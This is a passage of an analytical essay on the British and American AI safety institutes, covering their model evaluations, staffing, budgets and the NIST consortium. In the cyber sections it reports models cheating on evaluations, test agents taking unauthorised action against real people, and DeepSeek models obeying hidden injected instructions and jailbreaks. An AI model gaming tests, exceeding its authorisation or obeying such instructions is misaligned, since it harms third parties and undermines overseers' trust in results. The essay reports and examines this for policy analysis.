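NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the centre's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers applied a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in its work and meant to divert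 it from the user's task.

The cost finding was narrower than the headline that DeepSeek lagged on cost, because it compared the best DeepSeek model with only one American model. That model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less for similar performance.

The centre also found that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST measured this as the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. Censorship also concerns human-rights groups, but the centre studied it under a mandate to assess foreign influence and American competitiveness.

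Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, immediately announced that "American AI dominates" and that the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security figures give some support to a warning about DeepSeek, but not to one about every foreign model.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI published on 1 May 2026, was more careful. It used nine benchmarks in five subjects and combined the scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

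pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. The centre estimated the values that best fit the results, gave each subject equal weight and converted capability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

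The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95% | 96% |
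| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Translating programs between languages | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber challenges | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |

DeepSeek had not reported results for the last three benchmarks. It may have chosen benchmarks on which its model scored well, or the model may have learned from public test questions. To guard against suspicion that it had also chosen benchmarks selectively, the centre fixed its list before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. But outsiders cannot repeat PortBench, which showed one of the largest gaps.

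The eight-month estimate depends on what is measured. In July, AISI found that on cyber tasks alone, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The American centre also reported that V4 cost less than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its 2025 finding on cost. The centre would have had reason to omit this result if it only wanted to promote American products.

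### British cyber tests, April to December 2026

The UK institute uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find and use a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must combine many steps into a complete attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* appeared in April, soon after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

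A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates industrial equipment. Mythos failed there in April, but AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A month later, a newer version of Mythos finished both ranges in AISI's tests (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

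| Month in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
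| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The December figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which adds that an unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Zero Energy was harder than the earlier ranges. It had stronger security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, when building its new ranges.

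In April, AISI had warned that its ranges lacked defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. It planned to add active monitoring and incident response. Zero Energy only partly met that aim. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the simulation and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were also off. The fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The results are strong evidence of what the models can do, but they don't show how likely an attack on a particular company's network is to succeed.

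The NCSC used the findings immediately. It states its view in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

Independent researchers had already checked the claims about Mythos against other public evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* discussed the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many tests and had not caused a catastrophe after OpenAI launched it.

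AISI has also published findings that reflect badly on its own work. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes raw success rates harder to trust. Later it disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### DualChem, October 2026

In the fourth case, a company published the result. Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, signed a research agreement with the US institute in February 2025. The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026 and concerns dual-use chemistry, which is knowledge that can serve legitimate research or cause harm.

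*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that government specialists helped set the scope and the question categories. Chemists wrote 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and purification, and PhD-level experts reviewed them. Earlier safety tests often used openly malicious requests, which a model can learn to recognise. DualChem instead uses questions that an honest student or a dangerous person might ask in the same words.

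Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. The researchers also gave tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32% to about 48% when they had a model's help. With that help, they did about as well as an average model working alone, so most of the improvement may have come from the model.

The safety result is more worrying than the scores. Models frequently identified a possible harmful use for a question and then answered it anyway. Their assessments of how serious the danger was also agreed only weakly with the experts'. Developers could use this finding to improve refusals, although refusing every ambiguous question would also block honest chemists.

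Scale expects government agencies to be the main users. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that officials should analyse the results and decide policy. He also offered to build similar tests in any subject the government cares about, which gives the company a commercial interest in showing that such tests are needed. Scale has kept the questions private so that models cannot train on them, but this means critics have to take the quality of the questions largely on trust.

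### Two reports written for everyone

A single evaluation usually answers a question from one government or one part of the AI industry. Two larger publications were meant to give people with different priorities a common set of facts.

The UK institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of evaluations. Finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, took ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. Developers could cite that result, while safety campaigners could cite rising success on cyber tasks. The institute also surveyed the British public and found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact, but the report had no separate chapter on discrimination.

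The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace as well. A reader who cites the December report's trend lines is therefore likely to understate the speed of change.

The International AI Safety Report has a wider range of authors. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and the UK institute hosts the secretariat that organises the writing. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. A panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD advised the writers, who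 kept control of the text.

The 2025 edition brought together people who seldom work on the same document. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction. They also included Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of many claims about AI's power. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. Reviewers did not necessarily agree with the result, but the advisers and reviewers were a much broader group than any that had worked on the institutes' model tests.

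Citations are weaker evidence of common ground, because many come from people outside the three coalitions. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which three scholars led for the state's governor in 2025, used the international report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), a technical security paper, cites the international report's 2026 edition alongside the EU's AI Act and a NIST draft on misuse. Such references show that lawmakers' advisers and engineers find the report useful, but not that opposing parties, such as a trade union and a developer, have used it to settle a disagreement.

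The 2026 edition also gave groups focused on present harms less to cite. It dropped the 2025 edition's separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems. It did keep a section on jobs and add one on human autonomy.

### What a test of a model can miss

In all four cases, testers set a task for a model or for a person using one. Many of the harms described in the 2023 open letter arise differently. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants. The model may be accurate on average and refuse every dangerous request, yet still harm an applicant if the records it receives are wrong, if managers accept its ranking without checking it, or if nobody can appeal. Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these problems.

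In *Under the radar?* (2024), Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew of the Ada Lovelace Institute developed this objection from a review of research and interviews with 16 experts, four of whom worked for AI developers. They found that evaluations were useful for exploring what models can do but could not establish that a model was safe, because safety depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what protections. Interviewees also said that a model may have seen the test questions during training and that a developer can choose tests on which its model does well. The researchers wanted more evaluation of particular uses and more public involvement in deciding what to evaluate.

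In their Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that judging risk required considering many factors they had not covered, and that monitoring a released model under realistic conditions would support firmer conclusions. They planned further tests after release. UK AISI has since analysed 177,000 AI agent tools to learn what tasks people give agents, and has studied how chatbots respond when real users ask if the chatbot is human. It has also researched persuasion and sycophancy, and ran a pilot study with the UK government's Future of Work Unit on productivity in common workplace tasks.

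They can also argue that some dangers lie mostly in the model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon can misuse a model directly, without an employer or a benefits office being involved. A weakness in a general-purpose model may also affect many products built on it, so a single early test can protect many people. On this view, other bodies should examine particular uses, which matches the British government's position that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

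This is a good defence of model testing, but it only partly answers the objection. The productivity study measured how much more work people could do with AI, not whether automated decisions treat them fairly. Regulators can examine such decisions only if they have the staff and technical skill, and the institutes hold much of the government's expertise in AI. A government institute could start with systems that public bodies already use, because ministers could arrange access to the records and officials involved without relying on a frontier developer's goodwill.

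## Who staffs, leads and pays for the institutes

An intermediary has to understand the parties' disagreements, and most people who understand frontier AI well enough to do so have worked for one of the parties. Developers employ many of the engineers who know how to train and test large models. Much of the research on loss of control comes from small organisations in the catastrophic-risk coalition. In its founding paper for the UK institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that governments needed "sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise" of their own. Hiring from developers and safety groups can quickly provide the technical expertise, but it also gives everyone else a reason to question an institute's impartiality.

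*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star, describes the UK institute as staffed by former employees of OpenAI and Google. It reports that four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax and, when it refused, turned to their own algorithm.

### Recruitment in London

Rishi Sunak's government made the technology investor Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce in June 2023. Hogarth had called in the Financial Times for a slower race to "God-like" AI. He announced that he had £100 million to spend on AI safety and asked AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, passed on his appeal and said he seemed to take extinction risks seriously. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to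 use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe.

Within 11 weeks, according to Computer Weekly, the taskforce had researchers who had worked at the technology companies Microsoft and DeepMind, and at the safety research groups Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and Center for AI Safety. The first director, Oliver Ilott, came from government, where he had run Sunak's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team.

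The institute has mostly kept officials in charge of administration and former developer staff in charge of the science. The AI Security Institute says that Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led a research team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, a research director, also came from Oxford and the large laboratories, whose staff overlap. The advisory board consists of national-security and machine-learning figures, including Yoshua Bengio.

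The directors have had closer ties to the state. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported in 2025 that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Ilott. Transformer thought the choice would strengthen the institute's focus on national security. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and was replaced by Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped to set up the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that de Zoete had also founded a start-up. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to his biography on the UK government website, he had been the taskforce's head of safety and had earlier worked on the Covid response and on housing Ukrainian refugees.

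Some of these people also advise ministers directly. In August 2025 Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser, and the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) said she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute. The institute could therefore bring its findings to the prime minister through her, while unions and civil-rights groups had no comparable channel.

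### Rules for the chair's investments

Hogarth's conflict of interest was financial and fairly easy to define. According to Tech Monitor, he said he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups through Plural, his venture-capital firm. The terms of his appointment barred him from holding investments directly related to the taskforce's work.

DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* reports that he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department had judged it to be outside the taskforce's scope. The sale prices were based on the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he would not profit from any later rise caused by his own decisions or the AI boom. He kept a holding in Stability AI, which makes image-generating models, but arranged to take no personal profit from it.

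Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses. He kept working at Plural but took no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope.

These strict financial rules removed the investments that officials considered relevant, so their effect depended a good deal on what officials counted as relevant. The rules couldn't change Hogarth's opinions about AI risk, and none of the main requirements restricted where he could work afterwards. Tech Monitor reported that similar rules would apply to other taskforce members, but the published declaration covers only Hogarth.

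### Where people go next

Matt Clifford, who helped build the taskforce and organise the Bletchley summit, later took a job at Anthropic. In 2026 he resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, because of that job. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* stresses that nobody had accused him of anything improper, but adds that customers, suppliers and policymakers in British AI keep turning out to be the same small group of people.

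Others have gone to safety organisations. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He would continue to advise the institute. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy for two years, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation from October 2026, according to the foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

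Staff who expect to need a job at a developer or a safety charity may hesitate to offend either. These departures show that people move in both directions between the institute, industry and safety research, but none shows that anyone hesitated for this reason.

### Two early disputes in Washington

The US institute faced criticism over its connections before it had a director. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its plans to fund AI safety research. The Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the six, who included the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. They complained that NIST had been opaque and had not announced a competitive process for the planned grants. They were mainly concerned about a possible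 award to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with links to effective altruism and the AI industry.

This complaint about procedure was reasonable, because an open competition would have let other researchers apply. It did not mean that the signatories opposed the institute, and one of them, Jay Obernolte, later called for Congress to make it permanent.

VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported in March 2024 that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Christiano had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He was also associated with effective altruism and with longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight. The employees reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the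 institute's objectivity, and were angry that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had pushed the appointment through quickly and without telling them.

The story relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", and VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST, so it is weak evidence for how many scientists objected. The objection was easy to understand at an agency whose work is careful measurement, because Christiano had given an estimate that nobody can check against a reference standard. When a podcast host asked him about the chance of AI ending in doom, he answered "50/50" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

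Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment, with reservations. He thought Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order on AI required NIST to address. But he sympathised with scientists who had to build a testing programme for hypothetical risks, and said it would be a shame for NIST to lose its best people over one appointment.

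Raimondo went ahead and made Christiano head of AI safety in April. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists four other appointees, including Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, and Mark Latonero, from the White House science office. Raimondo said the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" (quoted in Government Executive, 2024).

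### A succession of American directors

Raimondo had named the institute's first leaders that February in the US Commerce Department announcement *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, left in early 2025, soon after President Trump took office.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic, but he lasted only four days. MeriTalk, a trade publication, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Commerce Department officials gave a milder account, saying that Burns was still going through the hiring process when they decided to move in "a different direction".

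At the time, the White House was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". If the Post's account is right, officials objected to Burns's connection with a company that had defied them. A general rule against hiring people who had worked for AI developers would also have excluded him for his time at OpenAI, but nobody reported that as the problem.

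Chris Fall, who replaced him, had no such history. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April announcement had called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a short stay.

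Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November the centre still had none, and its officials were by then informally reporting to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

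This turnover makes brokerage harder, because a company or campaign group that spends months building a relationship with one director may have to start again with the next. The London institute also changed directors twice between 2025 and 2026, but Leung, Irving and Burnikell gave it more continuity below director level.

### What the budgets buy

| Period | UK institute or its predecessor | US institute |
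|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million announced for the taskforce | None yet |
| 2024 | | Up to $10 million to set it up |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year planned | $10 million a year, as of November 2026 |

The British plan comes from a spending table that DSIT published before Andy Burnham abolished the department. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of Britain's, which is consistent with these figures, since £60 million is roughly $80 million. The American figure is no higher than the sum Senator Chuck Schumer announced in March 2024, although the centre has since tested dozens of models.

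The UK institute grew from dozens of staff to about 200 in two years. More than 100 of them are technical, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026. The £60 million comes to £300,000 per person, including computing, grants and offices. At that rate, $10 million would support about 25 people. This is a rough estimate, because the American centre can borrow experts from other agencies and the two bodies may count their costs differently. But it suggests that the Americans would find it much harder to keep specialists in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and safeguards working on several models at once.

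Running a test can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the Zero Energy range used about $50 of computing, so even a thousand such runs would use half of one per cent of the American institute's budget. Staff cost far more, because somebody has to build the simulated network, write questions that are not already on the internet, and work out whether a failure lies with the model or the test. The British government advertised its chief research officer's job at £230,000 to £240,000 a year, while the director, formally an equal partner, would earn between £100,000 and £162,500. The government was evidently willing to depart from its normal pay pattern to attract a scientist who could work for a developer instead.

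The British institute can also afford research that doesn't immediately produce test results. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams. These awards total more than three times the American centre's annual budget, though the project has outside partners, who may be paying for part of it.

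With $10 million, the American centre has to be selective or share the work. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark and Microsoft's promise to help develop tests and datasets are examples of sharing, and both give companies a part in designing the tests that governments use. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. More public money could make the centre less reliant on companies, even if a company asked for it.

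### Does experience bring bias?

VentureBeat describes critics of effective altruism who think its focus on extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Critics on the American right instead suspect that a network links safety charities to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a Biden adviser and the staff he hired had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. That story concerned the White House, not the institute, but a similar suspicion may help explain why Burns's time at Anthropic could end his appointment.

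The UK institute's programme gives some support to the charge about priorities. Its research areas include alignment, control and autonomy, which safety researchers were studying long before the government took an interest. A team of employment lawyers would probably have started with other subjects. Irving acknowledges in his farewell essay that people disagree widely about whether a loss of control is plausible. When the institute began its work on control, no developer had protections in place, so its staff had to simulate the defences before they could attack them.

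However, staff did not choose the programme alone. Ministers worried about terrorism and cyberattacks would have wanted much of it whoever they hired. The control research also proved relevant in practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced the kind of monitoring the institute had been simulating.

Former employees might also go easy on their old companies. The unflattering reports on Claude's safeguards and the blunt findings about OpenAI's models in December 2026 are evidence against this. Irving's own account is better evidence of how a background affects judgement. He writes that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer. After two years in government he called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks that company safety teams follow a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because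 of groupthink. His industry background shaped his view of which research mattered, and working elsewhere changed it, though this is only one man's account and he was also trying to recruit a successor.

Irving has since spoken openly about views that few developers would welcome. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says he expects superintelligence within two or three years and argues that fewer than ten people could slow the race if they agreed to. Someone serving industry's interests would be unlikely to hold these views, and they make it easier to believe that the institute's scientists shared the outlook of the catastrophic-risk coalition, as Hogarth's article had already suggested its first chair did.

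The best defence of such appointments is that a tester who has trained large models is more likely to notice when a poor score comes from a faulty set-up, or when a company's explanation does not make sense. People hired from elsewhere bring other loyalties. An intelligence official may see every risk as a security problem, and a political appointee may worry about the White House. Fall's three months in Washington were too short to show whether a director from outside the industry would do better.

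A broker also has to worry about how its staff look to others, even if they are fair. Christiano upset people before he started work, and Burns lost his job before he could have favoured anyone. Rules like Hogarth's help with financial interests. To deal with staff members' beliefs and friendships, an institute can disclose them, publish enough of its methods for outsiders to check, and put people with different views on the same team.

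### Who is missing

The last of these remedies has hardly reached the present-harm coalition. As far as their official biographies show, none of the directors, chief scientists and senior advisers that the two governments appointed in these years came from a trade union, civil-rights organisation or consumer group. Reich and Latonero, in Washington in 2024, came closest because they had experience in political science and public policy, but Reich came from a university and Latonero from the White House. More junior staff may have such backgrounds.

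The UK institute's 2026 advertisement for a director also did not ask for experience with unions or campaign groups, which suggests that the omission was not an oversight in one round of hiring. It mentioned public trust, but required candidates to show that they could build relationships "across government, industry and academia". The director would deal with national-security agencies and foreign governments.

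Scarcity explains the hiring of former OpenAI and DeepMind staff, but it cannot explain this gap. Few of the people who advise workers or benefit claimants about automated decisions could command £240,000 a year. The UK institute would need some of these advisers to provide the "sociotechnical expertise" that the British government promised in 2023.

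## How outside groups are consulted

Governments can consult unions and campaign groups without hiring people from them. They can invite these groups to meetings, ask for written comments on a draft or set up a body for them to join. The US institute took the third approach in February 2024, when NIST launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Frontier developers, safety researchers, civil-rights groups and the technology arm of the AFL-CIO union federation joined. The consortium is the clearest attempt by either government to bring the three coalitions together.

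### Who joined the consortium

NIST invited letters of interest in its AI Safety Institute Consortium from any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. It received more than 600 by 15 January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Each organisation it selected had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that federal laboratories use for joint work with outsiders. Members would help build a "measurement science for trustworthy and responsible AI" and put NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks into practice. These terms were probably easier to meet for a company with models and engineers than for a small charity, which would have to spare staff for technical work.

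NIST's (2024) launch list has 225 entries but includes the non-profit Humane Intelligence twice, leaving 224 members. The table sorts them by main activity.

| Type of member | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade bodies | 129 | OpenAI, Deere & Company, Bank Policy Institute |
| Universities | 37 | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton |
| Present-harm groups | 14 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, National Fair Housing Alliance, UnidosUS |
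| Catastrophic-risk groups | 8 | Center for AI Safety, METR, Redwood Research |
| Others | 36 | RAND, the engineering body IEEE, the State of Kansas |

Some of these classifications are debatable. METR, for example, tests models for developers but is counted here with the catastrophic-risk groups because that risk is its main concern. Companies outnumbered present-harm groups by about nine to one, and reclassifying a few members would not change that overall picture. However, most of the 129 companies do not build frontier models. Many are banks, consultancies, manufacturers or software firms that use AI and might want stricter testing of what they buy.

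NIST did not set quotas for the different groups. TechRepublic reported in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* that the Future of Life Institute, a prominent safety organisation that had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, was missing. Members from different coalitions welcomed the project. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that cooperation between industry, government and civil society was essential for common standards. The World Privacy Forum, a public-interest research group, was pleased to take part and said it would focus on how complex data systems affect people and their privacy.

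### What the members did

The members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then, more than 290 members were working on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and model security.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three presentations by members. One covered a template that organisations could use to share information about how they manage the risks of generative AI. Another was about evaluating whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, including how to measure the model's abilities and describe the likely attackers. The last covered the difficulty of protecting models that companies offer as an online service.

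The first could be useful to a civil-rights group, because a company's report on generative AI might cover discrimination. The other two addressed deliberate misuse, which was closer to the concerns of safety researchers and developers.

It is hard to say more because NIST has published so little. Its 2023 FAQs promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but in May 2026 FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the AFL-CIO and OpenAI ever argued over a draft in the same working group or only appeared on the same list.

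### The new agreement of March 2025

NIST sent the members a revised agreement in March 2025, three months before the institute changed its name. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED story, reported that the agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. It instead asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST had also removed references to labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, both ways of dealing with deepfakes.

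The new wording followed a January executive order in which President Trump called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Ideological bias is a different problem from discrimination: a model might favour one party's view of immigration, which is ideological bias, or rate a job applicant lower because of her name, which is discrimination. Genevieve Smith (2025) pointed out that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs, and called the change short-sighted.

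NIST's later publications support WIRED's account. Its page for new applicants, updated in October 2026, lists the expertise NIST wants, including security vulnerabilities, governance, workforce skills, psychometrics and economic analysis. The list does not include safety, responsible AI or fairness. NIST now promises a measurement science "for super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, whereas in 2023 it promised one "for trustworthy and responsible AI".

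The revision affected the coalitions unequally. A safety researcher who studied biological misuse could continue under the heading of security, but the agreement no longer included a fair-housing group's reason for taking part.

### Does the consortium still meet?

The consortium still exists, but no public evidence shows how often it meets. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members, with a focus on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, said activities would "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that little had been happening. NIST updated the list of members on 20 October, so it was still administering the consortium then.

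NIST planned six task groups. Four deal with methods: preliminary drafts of testing standards, the labelling of data on AI risks, gaps in the science of evaluation, and templates for documenting AI systems. A fifth restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security. The sixth has "bias" in its name, but it covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST will run it with IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, to make language models dependable for intelligence analysts.

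The membership had also changed by October 2026, when NIST's list had 190 entries, including a few repeats. Six were present-harm groups, down from 14 at the launch. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI and a partnership of Hispanic organisations remained from the original list, alongside Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum. The AFL-CIO's institute, Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, UnidosUS and the Leadership Conference's civil-rights centre were no longer listed. The number of catastrophic-risk groups had risen from eight to ten, with the Future of Life Institute now among them.

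NIST gave no reasons for the departures. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new direction, and some may have refused. Others may have closed, lost interest or missed the paperwork. The departures were not limited to civil-rights groups, as Bank of America, Visa and the AI company Hugging Face also disappeared from the list. But the AFL-CIO's institute was the only union body at the launch, and without it organised labour is not represented.

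The amendment also limits what members can say. They may describe their participation in one approved statement, and NIST told them they should make no "further public statements" about the consortium. They may repost NIST's announcements, and they are supposed to send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance before publishing them. A company can accept these limits quite easily, but campaign groups do much of their work by criticising institutions in public. A group that joins may learn more about NIST's plans but be less able to tell its supporters what it thinks of those plans.

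According to the Federal Register notice from NIST (2026), the agency will review new applications about twice a year. It selects qualified applicants in the order they apply, so the balance between coalitions depends on who applies and meets the technical requirements.

### How comments changed the misuse guidance

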